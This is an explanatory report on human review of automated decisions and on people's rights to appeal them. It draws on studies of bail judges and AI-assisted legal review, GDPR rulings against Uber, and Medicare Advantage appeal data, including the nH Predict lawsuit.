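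Overrides can widen a racial gap even when the advice is the same for everyone. Albright found that, among defendants with identical risk scores, lenient recommendations increased the difference between Black and white defendants in how often they received lenient bail decisions. In an earlier version of that research, which De-Arteaga and colleagues describe, the difference grew because judges in whiter counties followed the recommendations more often and because judges overrode low and moderate risk scores more often for Black defendants.

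The call workers in Allegheny County did not show this pattern. After the launch, the share of reports they investigated fell slightly for Black children and rose slightly for white children. The better bail judges were also fairer than the algorithm. It is therefore unsafe to assume that human review either removes bias or adds it. Kaya and Bogers (2026), who study recruitment, point out that few researchers have compared the fairness of decisions by people, by AI and by people with AI help.

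### Green's objection to oversight rules

Requiring human review may do harm if reviewers often miss errors. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 documents, including laws, bills, official guidance and manuals. Some restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, some require that officials keep their discretion, and some require "meaningful" oversight without defining it.

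Green argues that rules requiring human review exist because people doubt whether an algorithm is accurate, fair or flexible enough. The rules assume that a reviewer will make up for these faults, but most of the evidence suggests that reviewers cannot do so reliably. The rules therefore ease people's doubts without fixing the faults, and an agency can adopt a system that nobody would have accepted without a reviewer. When the system harms someone, the agency and its supplier can blame the official who should have caught the error.

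One of Green's examples is *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, at sentencing. The court relied on judges' discretion to guard against the tool's errors. It upheld Loomis's sentence, reasoning that the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. But the score is useful only if it changes some sentences, and in those cases it has to be accurate.

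In another case, Detroit police arrested an innocent Black man after a false facial recognition match. The companies that supplied the system and the police chief all blamed the investigators, although the chief also admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Police in London judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they really were.

The first part of Green's argument is empirical, and later research only partly supports it. It holds for most of the bail judges but not for a minority, and Green himself mentions the Allegheny County study as an exception. The second part, that oversight rules make people accept bad systems, rests on revealing cases rather than any measure of how often this happens.

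Green also argues that even perfect reviewers would not fix a system that is unjust when it works as intended, such as one that expands surveillance. Good review would make such a system harder to oppose. This objection does not apply to every system. If the income check's only flaw is that it sometimes misreads earnings, reviewers who reliably caught those errors would be a good reason to keep it.

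### Ways to improve review

The evidence that better training would solve the problem is weak. Research cited by Green finds that training reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* describes an experiment in which people failed to learn to disregard poor recommendations, even when they were told how the algorithm worked. Angelova and colleagues suggest teaching judges to consider whether a defendant can afford bail, as the better judges do, which is plausible but not tested in their study.

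Changing the order of the work looks more promising. Green cites experiments in which people made better use of an algorithm if they made a provisional decision before seeing its suggestion. In the benefits office, a caseworker would calculate the cleaner's monthly income from her payslips before the screen displayed the software's figure. The caseworker would then be unlikely to miss the difference between 1,000 and 12,000, but would have to do the whole calculation for every case she reviewed.

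An agency can limit that cost by sending people only the cases where they are likely to help. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study of medical diagnosis in which dividing cases between a machine and human experts was more accurate than using either alone. Choosing the right cases is difficult because a system can be confident and wrong, as the benefits software probably was about the cleaner.

Agencies can also measure how well their reviewers perform. ZEW (2023), a German economic research institute, proposed testing human oversight and not relying on it where the tests show that it fails to prevent harm or increases it. Such tests are useful because reviewers can differ in ways that are otherwise hard to see. The bail study found large differences between judges that were not apparent from their experience or override rates. But the tests are also difficult, and even with an average of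 about 610 cases per judge, most of the study's individual estimates were too imprecise to reliably identify the good judges.

A benefits agency would face the same problem. Suppose a caseworker made 40 overrides last year and a check finds that 24 of them (60%) were right. With so few cases, her long-run rate could plausibly be anywhere from 45% to 75%, so the agency could not tell whether her overrides help. It would need more than 90 overrides with the same success rate to be reasonably confident that she is right more than half the time. Testing a whole office, or one kind of override, takes much less time than testing each person, but an office-wide average would hide people like the better judges.

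Green proposes moving the main check from the individual reviewer to the institution. Before an agency uses an algorithm in high-stakes decisions, it would have to explain in writing why the algorithm is suitable and provide evidence that any proposed human oversight works. It would then publish the explanation and wait for public review and approval. The table shows how Green would divide the work between people and algorithms.

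| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm is not trustworthy | People decide; the algorithm helps only where rigorous research shows a benefit | People decide alone |
| Algorithm is trustworthy | The algorithm decides most or all cases | People decide; the algorithm helps only where rigorous research shows a benefit |

Comparing a claimant's income with a legal limit needs little discretion, so a benefits agency could let software do most of these comparisons once tests had shown that it reads incomes correctly. Deciding whether a family should lose its benefit for missing an appointment needs much more discretion.

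Green argues for this proposal but does not report a trial of it. An agency could treat the written justification as a formality, and the public may lack the expertise to challenge it. One clear advantage over the other proposals is that the agency must find out whether review works before anyone depends on it, whereas training or measuring reviewers usually begins after the system is in use.

### AI help for reviewers

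AI can also help people check documents faster. After their audit of the Los Angeles court, Worledge and colleagues built an assistant that uses OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to help review default judgments. For each legal requirement, it retrieves the relevant pages, extracts quotations and tables, and confirms that they appear in the original documents. It then recommends whether to mark the requirement as satisfied, with links to the evidence.

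The researchers gave 66 law students 80 minutes of training and randomly assigned them to work with or without the assistant. Each student reviewed 12 cases, with up to ten minutes for each. Students with the assistant were right 5.3 percentage points more often and spent 25.9% less time per requirement on average. The table compares accuracy for each of the seven requirements.

| Requirement | Students alone | Students with assistant | Assistant alone |
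|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment, and claim within the time limit | 78% | 88% | 87% |
| Balance when the original lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 95% | 94% |
| Debtor's last known address | 85% | 92% | 89% |
| Record of who has owned the debt | 88% | 93% | 92% |
| Evidence that the debtor agreed to the debt | 95% | 98% | 96% |
| Sworn declaration | 97% | 99% | 98% |
| Sum requested matches the original complaint | 90% | 91% | 93% |

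Gains were largest for requirements that involved searching many pages, because checking a quoted date is quicker than finding it. Similarly, in an earlier experiment with 206 law students, which Worledge and colleagues cite, highlighting relevant passages cut the time by 30% with no measured loss of quality, while AI summaries improved neither speed nor quality. Both results suggest that an assistant is most useful when it directs the reviewer to evidence. For example, a link to the payslip would help a caseworker more than a paragraph explaining why the income is too high.

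The students caught most of the assistant's mistakes but accepted some that unaided students had avoided. They did slightly better than the assistant alone on six of the seven requirements, although these differences were not statistically significant. They did slightly worse than it on the sum requested.

The experiment included few serious defects. Students correctly rejected 9 of the 11 reviews in which a defect should have prevented judgment, up from 8. The evidence is somewhat stronger for defects that should have reduced the sum, where correct rejections rose from 11 to 17 out of 18.

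The students were also new to the work, and they had a checklist and more than twice the court's usual time. Court attorneys have more experience, but they might check less carefully after months of mostly correct recommendations. Worledge and colleagues plan a year-long study at the court, which should show whether this happens.

The marketplace system that Du and colleagues built instead predicts what the second reviewer will decide about an appeal that the first reviewer rejected. It uses Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and records of past appeals to identify which checks reviewers made in similar cases, then looks for evidence of each check in the new case. It recommends approval or rejection, or requests more information if an essential check is missing, for example by asking the seller for the original invoice.

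This last option is a form of selective review that does not depend on the model's confidence. If a rule had barred the benefits software from refusing a claim without matching the income to a payslip, it would have had to request the cleaner's payslips even if its confidence about her earnings was high.

In the main test, the system agreed with the second reviewers in 95.8% of cases, compared with 70.8% for a language model alone and 87.5% for a language model that could ask for more information. But the test set had only 27 cases, 19 of which the second reviewer had overturned. These three percentages fit whole numbers of cases out of 24 (23, 17 and 21) but not out of 27, while the results for three other methods fit 27, so the methods may not all have been tested on the same cases. Even if they were, the best method beat the next best by only two cases.

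The system then ran on 136 live appeals over about four weeks in early 2026. Du and colleagues report 97.1% agreement with the second reviewers in one place and 96.3% in another, a difference of one case. The second reviewers agreed with all 47 of the system's approvals. Du and colleagues attribute the disagreements to checks that only people could make, such as inspecting stock in a warehouse, and say the system correctly asked for more information in those cases. But their figures imply that in one of them the system instead rejected an appeal that the second reviewer granted.

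Measuring agreement with reviewers is also a weaker test than measuring correctness. If second reviewers tend to disbelieve small suppliers' invoices, a system that learns from their decisions will probably do the same and still score well. The score would also be too high if reviewers saw the system's recommendation before deciding. Only a blind re-check of some appeals would reveal the errors the reviewers and the system share.

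## How a person appeals an automated decision

The person affected by a decision often has better facts than the organisation's internal reviewers. The cleaner whose benefit claim the software refused knows what she earns, and an appeal lets her supply that fact. But she can lose a sound case if she never learns of the decision, doesn't understand it, objects too late or can't reach someone with the power to change it.

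### From the refusal to the remedy

The benefits agency sends the cleaner a letter, so she knows there is a decision to appeal. Other people get no notice. A job applicant rejected by a screening program may never hear back, which leaves him with no date, reference number or decision to object to. Even a clear refusal may not mention that software was involved, and the applicant will look for a mistake in her own form instead of in the processing.

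She also needs reasons she can check. The income figure the software used will show her the mistake, whereas "income over the limit" won't. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, argue that asking people to confirm the data on file is an easier and more reliable way to find such errors than explaining how the model works.

The deadline for an appeal may pass before a person receives the personal data they have requested. In Britain, someone refused housing benefit normally has one month to appeal. An organisation usually has a month to answer a request for personal data, and can take up to three if the request is complicated. The agency can avoid this problem by accepting a one-line appeal and letting the claimant add arguments later.

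The refusal usually stands while the appeal is pending. The US Supreme Court held in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) that a state must offer a hearing before it cuts off someone's welfare payments, but in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) it allowed disability payments to stop before a hearing. Neither case would help the cleaner, who is applying for the first time and has no payments to continue. If the appeal takes three months, she may move out or give up before she gets an answer. An interim award would keep her housed, although she might have to repay it if she lost.

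The choice of reviewer matters because people dislike admitting their own mistakes. US federal rules for employers' health plans require a reviewer who neither made the first decision nor works under the person who did. When software made the first decision, any employee meets that condition, so the rule no longer protects anyone. A reviewer who only reruns the claim through the same program will get the same answer. A more useful rule would require a reviewer who can see the original documents and does not report to the manager who bought the software.

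The cleaner's payslips are new evidence, which some procedures do not accept. The reviewer may be allowed to look only at the existing file, or the online form may accept a short statement but no attachments. In the marketplace appeals that Du and colleagues studied, reviewers who reversed a rejection had often checked something new, so barring new evidence would probably remove much of the benefit of appealing.

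Finally, the agency has to tell the claimant the result and act on it. A reply that merely confirms the refusal gives her nothing to take to a tribunal. If she wins and the reviewer pays the missing benefit but leaves the wrong income on file, the software may refuse her again at the next reassessment. A full remedy includes paying the arrears, correcting the record and notifying any office that relied on the refusal.

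### A fresh decision or a check on the first one

A reviewer can decide the claim afresh, which lawyers call *de novo* review, or check only whether the first decision was reasonable. In Britain, a tribunal generally decides a benefit appeal afresh, while a court conducting judicial review asks whether the decision was lawful and within the range of reasonable ones.

The type of review could decide the cleaner's case. A reviewer who decides the claim afresh reads her payslips, finds an income of 1,000 a month and approves the claim. A reviewer who checks only whether the refusal was reasonable might see that the recorded income of 12,000 is over the limit and conclude that the refusal was reasonable on the information available. A careful reviewer would still ask whether it was reasonable to rely on that figure, but the procedure doesn't prompt that question.

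The usual arguments for deferring to a first decision are weak when software made it. Courts defer to officials because they heard the witnesses, have expert knowledge or exercise discretion that parliament gave them. The income check involves no testimony and no discretion. A better argument for deference is that software may be right more often than the person reviewing it, as the algorithm was in the study of bail judges.

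The table compares the two standards using invented figures. Reviewers who decide the case afresh reverse 85% of wrong refusals and 15% of right ones. Those who check whether the refusal was reasonable reverse 40% of wrong refusals and 1% of right ones.

| Wrong refusals among 1,000 appeals | Type of review | Wrong refusals left | Wrong payments created | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | Fresh decision | 45 | 105 | 150 |
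| 300 | Reasonableness check | 180 | 7 | 187 |
| 100 | Fresh decision | 15 | 135 | 150 |
| 100 | Reasonableness check | 60 | 9 | 69 |

When few appeals are well founded, the reasonableness check leaves fewer errors in total, because reviewers who decide afresh wrongly reverse many correct refusals. If a wrong refusal again counts four times as much as a wrong payment, deciding afresh does less harm in both situations.

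An agency could also have reviewers defer more on questions of judgment than on questions of fact. A reviewer has little reason to defer to anyone about whether a cleaner earns 1,000 or 12,000 a month, because only one answer is right. Whether a family had a good excuse for missing an appointment may have two defensible answers, and deferring to an experienced caseworker on that question at least keeps decisions consistent.

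### Evidence that opens a review and evidence that wins it

Suppose a bank's software refuses a woman a loan of 12,000. The bank's records show that she earns 2,500 a month and pays 1,200 towards existing debts, which is 48% of her income and above the bank's limit of 40%. However, the 1,200 includes 300 for a car loan that she finished repaying in the spring, so she actually pays 900 a month, or 36%.

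Huang and Grote define contestability as giving a person information they can use as grounds for demanding that a decision be revoked. They adopt a triggering standard, under which the information has to show a serious possibility of error, enough to start a review. They distinguish this from an overturn standard, under which the information has to be enough to reverse the decision.

The applicant's arithmetic meets the standard for triggering a review because it gives the bank a specific reason to doubt its records. To overturn the refusal, she needs a letter from the car lender confirming that she owes nothing, and the bank, which is the only party that can rerun the application, has to run it at 36% and get an approval. If the bank requires proof that the decision was wrong before it opens a review, she can't provide it, because only a review could produce that evidence.

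Whether she finds the error depends on what the bank has told her. Banks can give a counterfactual explanation, which describes a change in the data that would have changed the result. If the bank tells her "You would have been approved if your debt payments had been below 1,000 a month", she would notice the error at once. "You would have been approved for a loan of 9,000" may be equally true, but it would hide the error. Huang and Grote call this the Rashomon problem. Many counterfactuals are true of the same decision, and no procedure reliably selects the one a particular person needs.

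The problem is worse when the suspected error is discrimination. A model that rejects a Black woman might still reject her if she were white or if she were a man, but accept her if she were a white man. To rule out discrimination, someone has to test combinations of characteristics as well as each one alone. Even if each characteristic has only one alternative value, two characteristics require three tests and five require 31. A company that wants to win the appeal can also choose which explanations to give.

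Most research on counterfactual explanations is about "recourse" rather than appeal. In this literature, recourse means advice on how to get a better decision next time, such as borrowing less, although NIST's Playbook uses the word to mean appeal. Such advice assumes that the refusal was correct. The customer who applied for a 12,000 car loan has no reason to borrow less, because the bank's figure is wrong.

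Huang and Grote propose letting people ask the model a limited number of their own questions, with help from a case worker who knows the law, the subject and the model's past mistakes. An applicant with a car loan, for example, could ask what the model would have decided without it. The number of questions has to be limited because someone who asks enough of them may be able to copy the model or infer other people's data. The proposal is untested, and they don't claim it is the only workable design.

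Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, are more sceptical of explanations. They examine three common methods, including counterfactuals and LIME, which estimates how each item of data influences the model's output for people similar to the applicant. Suppose LIME indicates that asking for a larger loan would have improved her chances. Her intuition that this is wrong may well be right, but Freiesleben and colleagues prove that the conflict would then show only that the model makes an error somewhere among similar applicants, so its decision about her could still be correct.

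They identify three kinds of evidence that can justify a reversal by the lender's own standards. One is evidence that the data was incorrect. If her true share is 36% and the model approves applicants with that share, the lender must reverse the refusal. This argument depends on the model being sound, which a bank that relies on it can hardly deny.

Another is disagreement among equally good models. Developers make many arbitrary choices in training, and different choices can produce models that are equally accurate overall but disagree about individuals. Suppose the bank trains 100 such models and 30 of them would approve the loan. Whichever answer is right, at least 30 of the models are wrong about this applicant. Freiesleben and colleagues treat that 30% as a minimum probability that the decision is wrong. But the probability applies to the bank's way of picking a model, not to this particular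 refusal, because if refusal is right, the 30 models that would approve the loan are the ones in error. The disagreement is a strong reason to review her case but a weaker reason to reverse the decision.

The third kind consists of facts that the model does not use. In a variant of the example, the bank's records are correct and she does pay 1,200 a month, but she has signed a permanent contract for a job that starts next month and pays 3,500. This would bring her share down to 34%. The model has no field for a signed contract, so a counterfactual, which varies only the data the model uses, cannot reveal it. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore recommend that people be allowed to submit such facts, especially when the model is not very accurate or is uncertain about the case.

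They support this with a proof that adding evidence never increases the expected number of wrong decisions, provided that the predictions make the best possible use of it. Real appeals don't meet that condition. The bank has no model that includes job contracts, so a person has to estimate how much the contract improves the odds of repayment. Applicants also choose what to send. They will mention a new job but not an impending divorce, and a reviewer who forgets this will approve too many loans.

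The table applies both papers' ideas to the loan. Its last two columns are an interpretation of their arguments, and neither paper tested it.

| Evidence | Opens a review? | Overturns the refusal? |
|---|---|---|
| A larger loan would apparently have improved her chances | Probably | No |
| Her own calculation that her payments are 36% of income | Yes | Not without proof |
| The car lender's letter, and a rerun that approves the loan | Yes | Yes |
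| 30 of 100 equally good models would approve | Yes | Doubtful |
| A signed contract for a better-paid job | Yes | Yes, if the reviewer finds that it makes repayment likely enough |

The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Huang and Grote mainly ask what should get a case reopened, which an odd explanation can do, while Freiesleben and colleagues ask what should win the case. Huang and Grote also accept that a model can be wrong about one person for reasons outside its data. In their example, a model predicts chronic fatigue in a vegan because vegans often lack iron, but this man has a blood disorder that tends to cause excess iron.

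They differ more on discrimination. Huang and Grote think "you would have been offered an interview if you had been white" may be enough on its own to justify a challenge. Freiesleben and colleagues leave ethical challenges aside and hold the lender only to the principles it already accepts, so their scheme wouldn't help an applicant who objects to the principles themselves.

### When a human reviewer counts under the GDPR

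In the European Union, the applicant's main right to contest the refusal comes from Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The article restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. An organisation may make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented or a law authorises them. In the contract and consent cases, the person has at least the right to get human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision.

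Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the right to express a point of view should cover facts the model did not use. This reading is reasonable but not settled. They cite legal scholars Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban, who found the right to contest "barely articulated" in the regulation.

Because the right depends on the word "solely", a company can avoid it by showing that a person took part. In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal had to decide how much that person must contribute. Uber had accused four drivers of fraud and closed their accounts. According to *Uber judgment*, a summary by the law firm BDK Advokati, Uber's software used dozens of rules to detect possible fraud, and two members of a risk team then made the final decision. Internal protocols required them to consider facts beyond the software's findings.

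The district court had accepted this arrangement. According to the law firm De Clercq, it relied on Uber's account of a specialised team whose two reviewers had to agree, and concluded that human intervention had been meaningful. The appeal court disagreed about three of the four drivers, finding that Uber had not shown the review to be much more than "a purely symbolic act". The translation is from Fountain Court Chambers (2023), whose barrister Jacob Turner had advised the drivers' lawyer.

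The appeal court wanted evidence of what the reviewers had done. BDK Advokati reports that Uber did not explain how they had influenced the decisions, and that the court saw no sign that anyone had contacted the three drivers or asked for their side. WageIndicator's *April 2023* adds that the review team worked in Kraków. The court could point to no case in which the team had contacted a driver after a first warning and decided on the account after a conversation. Uber had interviewed the fourth driver before closing that driver's account, and the court considered this enough to make real human involvement plausible.

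Neither the number of reviewers nor a written protocol settled the question. The practical lesson for a bank or a benefits agency is to record which documents the reviewer opened, what she asked the applicant and how often reviewers depart from the software's result. An interview is useful evidence but not proof, since a company could hold one and ignore the answers. The ruling also depended on what Uber could show about four people, so a company with better records might have won with the same procedure.

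Because a person had really taken part in the fourth driver's case, the decision fell outside Article 22, and the driver also did not get the information about automated decision-making that the other three won. In the Dutch-language commentary *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, Metikoš (2023) criticises the court for tying the right to an explanation to solely automated decisions. An algorithm can be decisive even if a person signs the result. He notes that Austria's data protection authority had read the same provision more broadly in 2020.

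Uber also argued that an explanation would reveal trade secrets and help fraudsters. The court held that this could not justify withholding everything. As Metikoš explains, the companies had to disclose the factors in a decision and their relative weight at an aggregate level, in enough detail for a driver to understand the reasons. (One of the three linked judgments concerned Ola, another ride-hailing company.)

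A person can win in court and still not get a usable answer. In October 2023 the district court found that Uber had not yet given two of the drivers the explanation. *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply* states that penalties had accumulated at €4,000 a day, or 146 days' worth. This press release comes from ADCU, the union that supported the drivers and is a party to the dispute. Uber had sent more information about the human review that the appeal court had already dismissed.

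In August 2026 the Dutch Data Protection Authority fined Uber €824.99 million. CNIL, the French authority that had received the original complaint, explains in *Automated decisions* (2026) that the case covered temporary suspensions for suspected fraud and temporary and permanent deactivations for low ratings. The Dutch authority found no human intervention in these decisions. Uber plans to appeal, according to Sterling's *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. It denies ever having automated permanent deactivations and says the suspensions were usually brief.

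The fine came six years after the French drivers complained in 2020. It may deter other companies, but it didn't help drivers during the weeks they couldn't work. A separate collective claim, described in a document on the Dutch courts' website Rechtspraak, alleges that Uber's automated pay and ride allocation also violate Article 22.

In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender relies heavily on it. SCHUFA, the German credit agency in the case, had argued that the article didn't apply because it only calculated scores and lenders made the decisions. If our applicant's bank refuses nearly everyone with a low score from such an agency, she can invoke Article 22 against the agency even if a bank employee signs the refusal. But the agency can correct only the score, so she still needs the bank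 to reconsider the loan.

In February 2025 the Court ruled on what an explanation must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because of a credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually used, and that a mathematical formula did not meet this requirement. It suggested that describing how different data would have changed the result might be enough. If a company claims that the details are trade secrets, it must show them to the authority or court, which weighs the interests on each side.

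That suggestion is close to a counterfactual explanation and has the weaknesses that both 2026 papers describe. A bank could comply with the ruling by telling the applicant about the loan amount and omitting the debt payments. She would do better to also ask for a copy of her data, which the GDPR entitles her to.

### Other rights, and which apply in December 2026

Rights to appeal outside the GDPR vary a good deal, and several are not yet usable.

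| Law or policy | What it offers | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Human intervention, a chance to give one's view and a right to contest | Applicable since 2018 |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Similar safeguards, with fewer limits on automation | In force since February 2026 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | An explanation, but no appeal | Applicable on paper, probably without practical effect |
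| Digital Services Act, Articles 20 and 21 | A free complaint to the platform, then an outside body | Applicable since February 2024 |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | Human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate | Agencies' deadline passed in April 2026 |
| Colorado's 2024 AI law | Correction of data, and an appeal with human review if feasible | Uncertain |
| California's privacy regulations | An opt-out, or an appeal to a person | Duties begin on 1 January 2027 |

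The UK once had the same Article 22 as the EU. The UK's 2025 Act now lets organisations automate most significant decisions, with tighter limits where they use sensitive data such as health records. Organisations must tell people about the decision, let them make representations and contest it, and provide human intervention on request. These safeguards apply if there was no "meaningful human involvement", so British courts will face the same question as the court in Amsterdam. The European Commission proposed changes to the EU's Article 22 in November 2025, but they do not appear to have become law.

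Article 86 of the AI Act covers decisions in which a person took part, which fills part of the gap that Metikoš described. Anyone significantly affected by a decision that relies on certain high-risk systems can ask the deployer to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article gives no right to a different decision. Like the reporting duty in Article 73, it will probably have no practical effect until the postponed high-risk rules apply, in December 2027 at the earliest.

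The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, has the most complete procedure, so a person can have a clearer route of appeal over a deleted video than over a refused loan. When a platform removes a user's post or account, it must give the user a statement of reasons and at least six months to complain free of charge. It must not decide the complaint solely by automated means. The user can then go to a certified outside body, which normally has 90 days to decide, although its decision does not bind the platform. Small platforms are largely exempt.

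In the United States, memorandum M-25-21 (2025) from the White House budget office requires federal agencies to offer timely human review and a chance to appeal when "high-impact" AI harms someone. Agencies can waive the requirement, and individuals normally can't enforce such a memorandum in court. The memorandum also covers only the federal government. For a private loan, US law requires the lender to give the main reasons for a refusal, usually within 30 days, and lets the applicant dispute errors in her credit report. It does not generally require the lender to hear an appeal.

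Colorado went further in 2024, when its legislature passed a law letting people correct wrong data and appeal unfavourable decisions about loans, jobs, housing and similar matters. It later postponed the law to 30 June 2026, and lawmakers have been working on a narrower replacement with a later start date. Anyone in Colorado would need to check the current statute before relying on these rights.

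Under California's regulations, a business that uses software in place of human judgment for significant decisions generally has to let people opt out, but it can often avoid this by offering an appeal to someone with the authority to change the result. A business that automates only easy cases might find an opt-out cheaper, while one that refuses many people would probably prefer to hear appeals.

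### Whether everyone should have a right to contest

In *The Right to Contest AI* (*Columbia Law Review*, 2021), Kaminski and Urban argued for a general right to contest AI decisions. American proposals for AI regulation at the time relied mostly on measures such as audits and impact assessments, which examine a system as a whole. They wanted to add an individual right modelled on due process, the constitutional principle that the government must treat a person fairly before it takes away something important. An audit can establish that a model is right 95% of the time without showing whether it was wrong about a particular applicant, who may be the only person with the evidence.

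They also set out the choices a legislature would face. It can write fixed rules, such as a 30-day deadline for an answer, or a general standard such as "appropriate" review, which is more flexible but harder to enforce. It can also limit itself to procedure or add substantive rights that determine who should win. The GDPR leaves most of the procedure open, which is partly why a court had to establish what Uber's reviewers were required to do.

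The most obvious objection to supporting appeals is cost. Suppose a lender refuses 10,000 applications a month and 3% of the applicants appeal. At 40 minutes each, the 300 appeals take 200 hours, slightly more than one full-time employee works in a month. A bank can afford that. Giving every refused applicant equally good alternative models, tailored explanations and a case worker would cost far more, and it would make no sense for a €10 phone contract. Freiesleben and colleagues reply that if an organisation can't afford to support appeals, perhaps it should not automate the decision. A cheaper compromise is to show everyone their data and reserve full reviews for decisions with serious consequences.

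Some critics would drop the individual right and have independent institutions establish that a model is safe before anyone uses it, much as regulators do with medicines. They also ask why a bank should owe more explanation for a computer's decision than for a loan officer's. Huang and Grote acknowledge both points but object that these alternatives give the individual no role. The comparison with loan officers also overlooks that an applicant could tell a loan officer about the car loan during the interview.

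Appeals also cause delay, which matters most where acting late is dangerous. A bank may lose the money if it has to hear a customer before blocking a suspicious payment, so it can block the payment first and review the block within hours. Colorado's 2024 law made an exception for cases where waiting for an appeal might endanger someone's life or safety.

Gaming is a more serious worry for fraud detection than for lending. A driver who learns exactly which detours trigger an alert can stay just below the limit. But he can contest an accusation using a list of the factors without the thresholds, and the Amsterdam court ordered roughly that level of disclosure. In lending, much of what companies fear as gaming is legitimate. An applicant who finds that the bank still counts her old car loan and gets it removed makes the decision more accurate.

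The hardest objection to answer is that people don't use appeals equally. People with time, education and a lawyer are more likely to appeal, and Huang and Grote warn that those who already have advantages can also make better use of what they learn about a model. An appeal system could therefore correct errors mostly for people who were already better off. Case workers would help, as would forms that a tired person can complete on a phone in ten minutes. When one appeal succeeds, the agency can also correct every other claim with the same error without waiting for more appeals.

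## What appeal results reveal about a system

An agency that hears appeals also collects evidence about its software. If the cleaner wins because the software misread her earnings, the agency learns of a fault that probably affects other people. Large sets of appeal results exist for US health insurers and for online platforms in the European Union. In both, appeals often succeed, but the published figures can't show how often the original decisions were wrong.

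### Refused care in Medicare Advantage

Medicare is the US public health insurance scheme for people aged 65 and over and for some disabled people. Private insurers run a version of it called Medicare Advantage. They require prior authorisation for many expensive services, so a doctor who wants to send a patient to a nursing facility has to ask the insurer first. KFF, a health policy research organisation, analysed insurers' reports to the federal government in *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). The table gives its totals for 2024.

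| | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Requests decided | | 52.8 million |
| Requests refused, fully or partly | 7.7% of requests | 4.1 million |
| Refusals appealed | 11.5% of refusals | 470,000 |
| Refusals reversed, fully or partly | 80.7% of appeals | 380,000 |

KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) gives a lower overturn rate of 67% for 2025. This doesn't mean that appeals have become harder to win, because the new figure covers only the six largest insurers and only non-urgent requests. KFF also weighted the insurers by enrolment instead of by appeals, because they published percentages without counts. Kaiser Permanente, which reversed only 40% of appealed refusals in 2025, probably lowers the average by more than its share of appeals would justify, since its members appealed just 1.6% of refusals the year before.

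The average also hides large differences between types of care. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) brings together the results of two reports by the inspector general of the US health department on insurers' refusals to cover care after a hospital stay.

| Type of facility | Requests refused | Refusals appealed | Appeals won |
|---|---|---|---|
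| Long-term care hospital | 65% | 36% | 36% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 54% | 31% | 43% |
| Skilled nursing facility | 12% | 18% | 95% |

Insurers refused nursing facility care least often, yet they reversed nearly all of the refusals that patients appealed. A reversal may mean that the refusal was wrong, but KFF says the doctor may instead have supplied a missing document on appeal. KFF also says an insurer may reverse a refusal to avoid independent review, which is automatic if it upholds the refusal, because losing there would count against the plan's published quality rating. Insurers in two other markets, which have no automatic outside review, reversed fewer than half of appealed refusals in 2025.

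None of these figures shows automated decisions separately. Insurers must report how many requests they refused and how the appeals ended, but not whether software took part. Some use AI to review requests, so a refusal could have come from a program, from a nurse following a program's suggestion or from a doctor working alone.

The data come closest to measuring a particular tool in the figures for naviHealth, a contractor and subsidiary of UnitedHealth Group. According to HHS Office of Inspector General's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, naviHealth handled half of all nursing facility requests in June 2024 and refused 14% of them, compared with 11% where insurers handled requests themselves. Insurers later reversed 97% of the naviHealth refusals that patients appealed. These figures reflect the work of the company's staff as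 well as its software, and the inspector general's summary does not identify which refusals involved a prediction tool.

### The nH Predict lawsuit

naviHealth developed nH Predict, a tool that estimates how much care a patient will need after leaving hospital. In 2023 the families of two dead patients sued UnitedHealth in a federal court in Minnesota. They allege that the company used the tool to override doctors' judgments and wrongly refuse care that its Medicare Advantage plans should have covered.

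UnitedHealth disputes this. In a statement quoted by Ross and Herman, who investigated the tool for the health news site STAT, naviHealth said it used the tool only as a guide to the help a patient might need, not to make coverage decisions. STAT also reported that managers had set employees a goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the length the algorithm predicted, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial*. The court has not decided whether that report is accurate. If it is, staff had the authority to disagree with the tool but little freedom to do so.

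The case has moved slowly. In February 2025 the judge dismissed several claims but let the families continue with two, breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith (Becker's, *Judge allows lawsuit over UnitedHealth Medicare Advantage AI denials to move forward*). On 9 March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over a wide range of documents, granting the families' requests at least partly in six of seven categories (Becker's, *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*). In May the court reset the deadlines for evidence and for the families' request to represent other patients (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, 2026).

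By August UnitedHealth was seeking to add a "filed-rate" defence more than a year after the deadline, which the families oppose in *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion for Leave* (2026). This defence generally bars damages that would in effect change a price a regulator has approved. The central allegations are still unproven nearly three years after the suit began. The documents could eventually show how often staff departed from the tool's predictions, which the national appeal figures cannot show.

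### Appeals against online platforms

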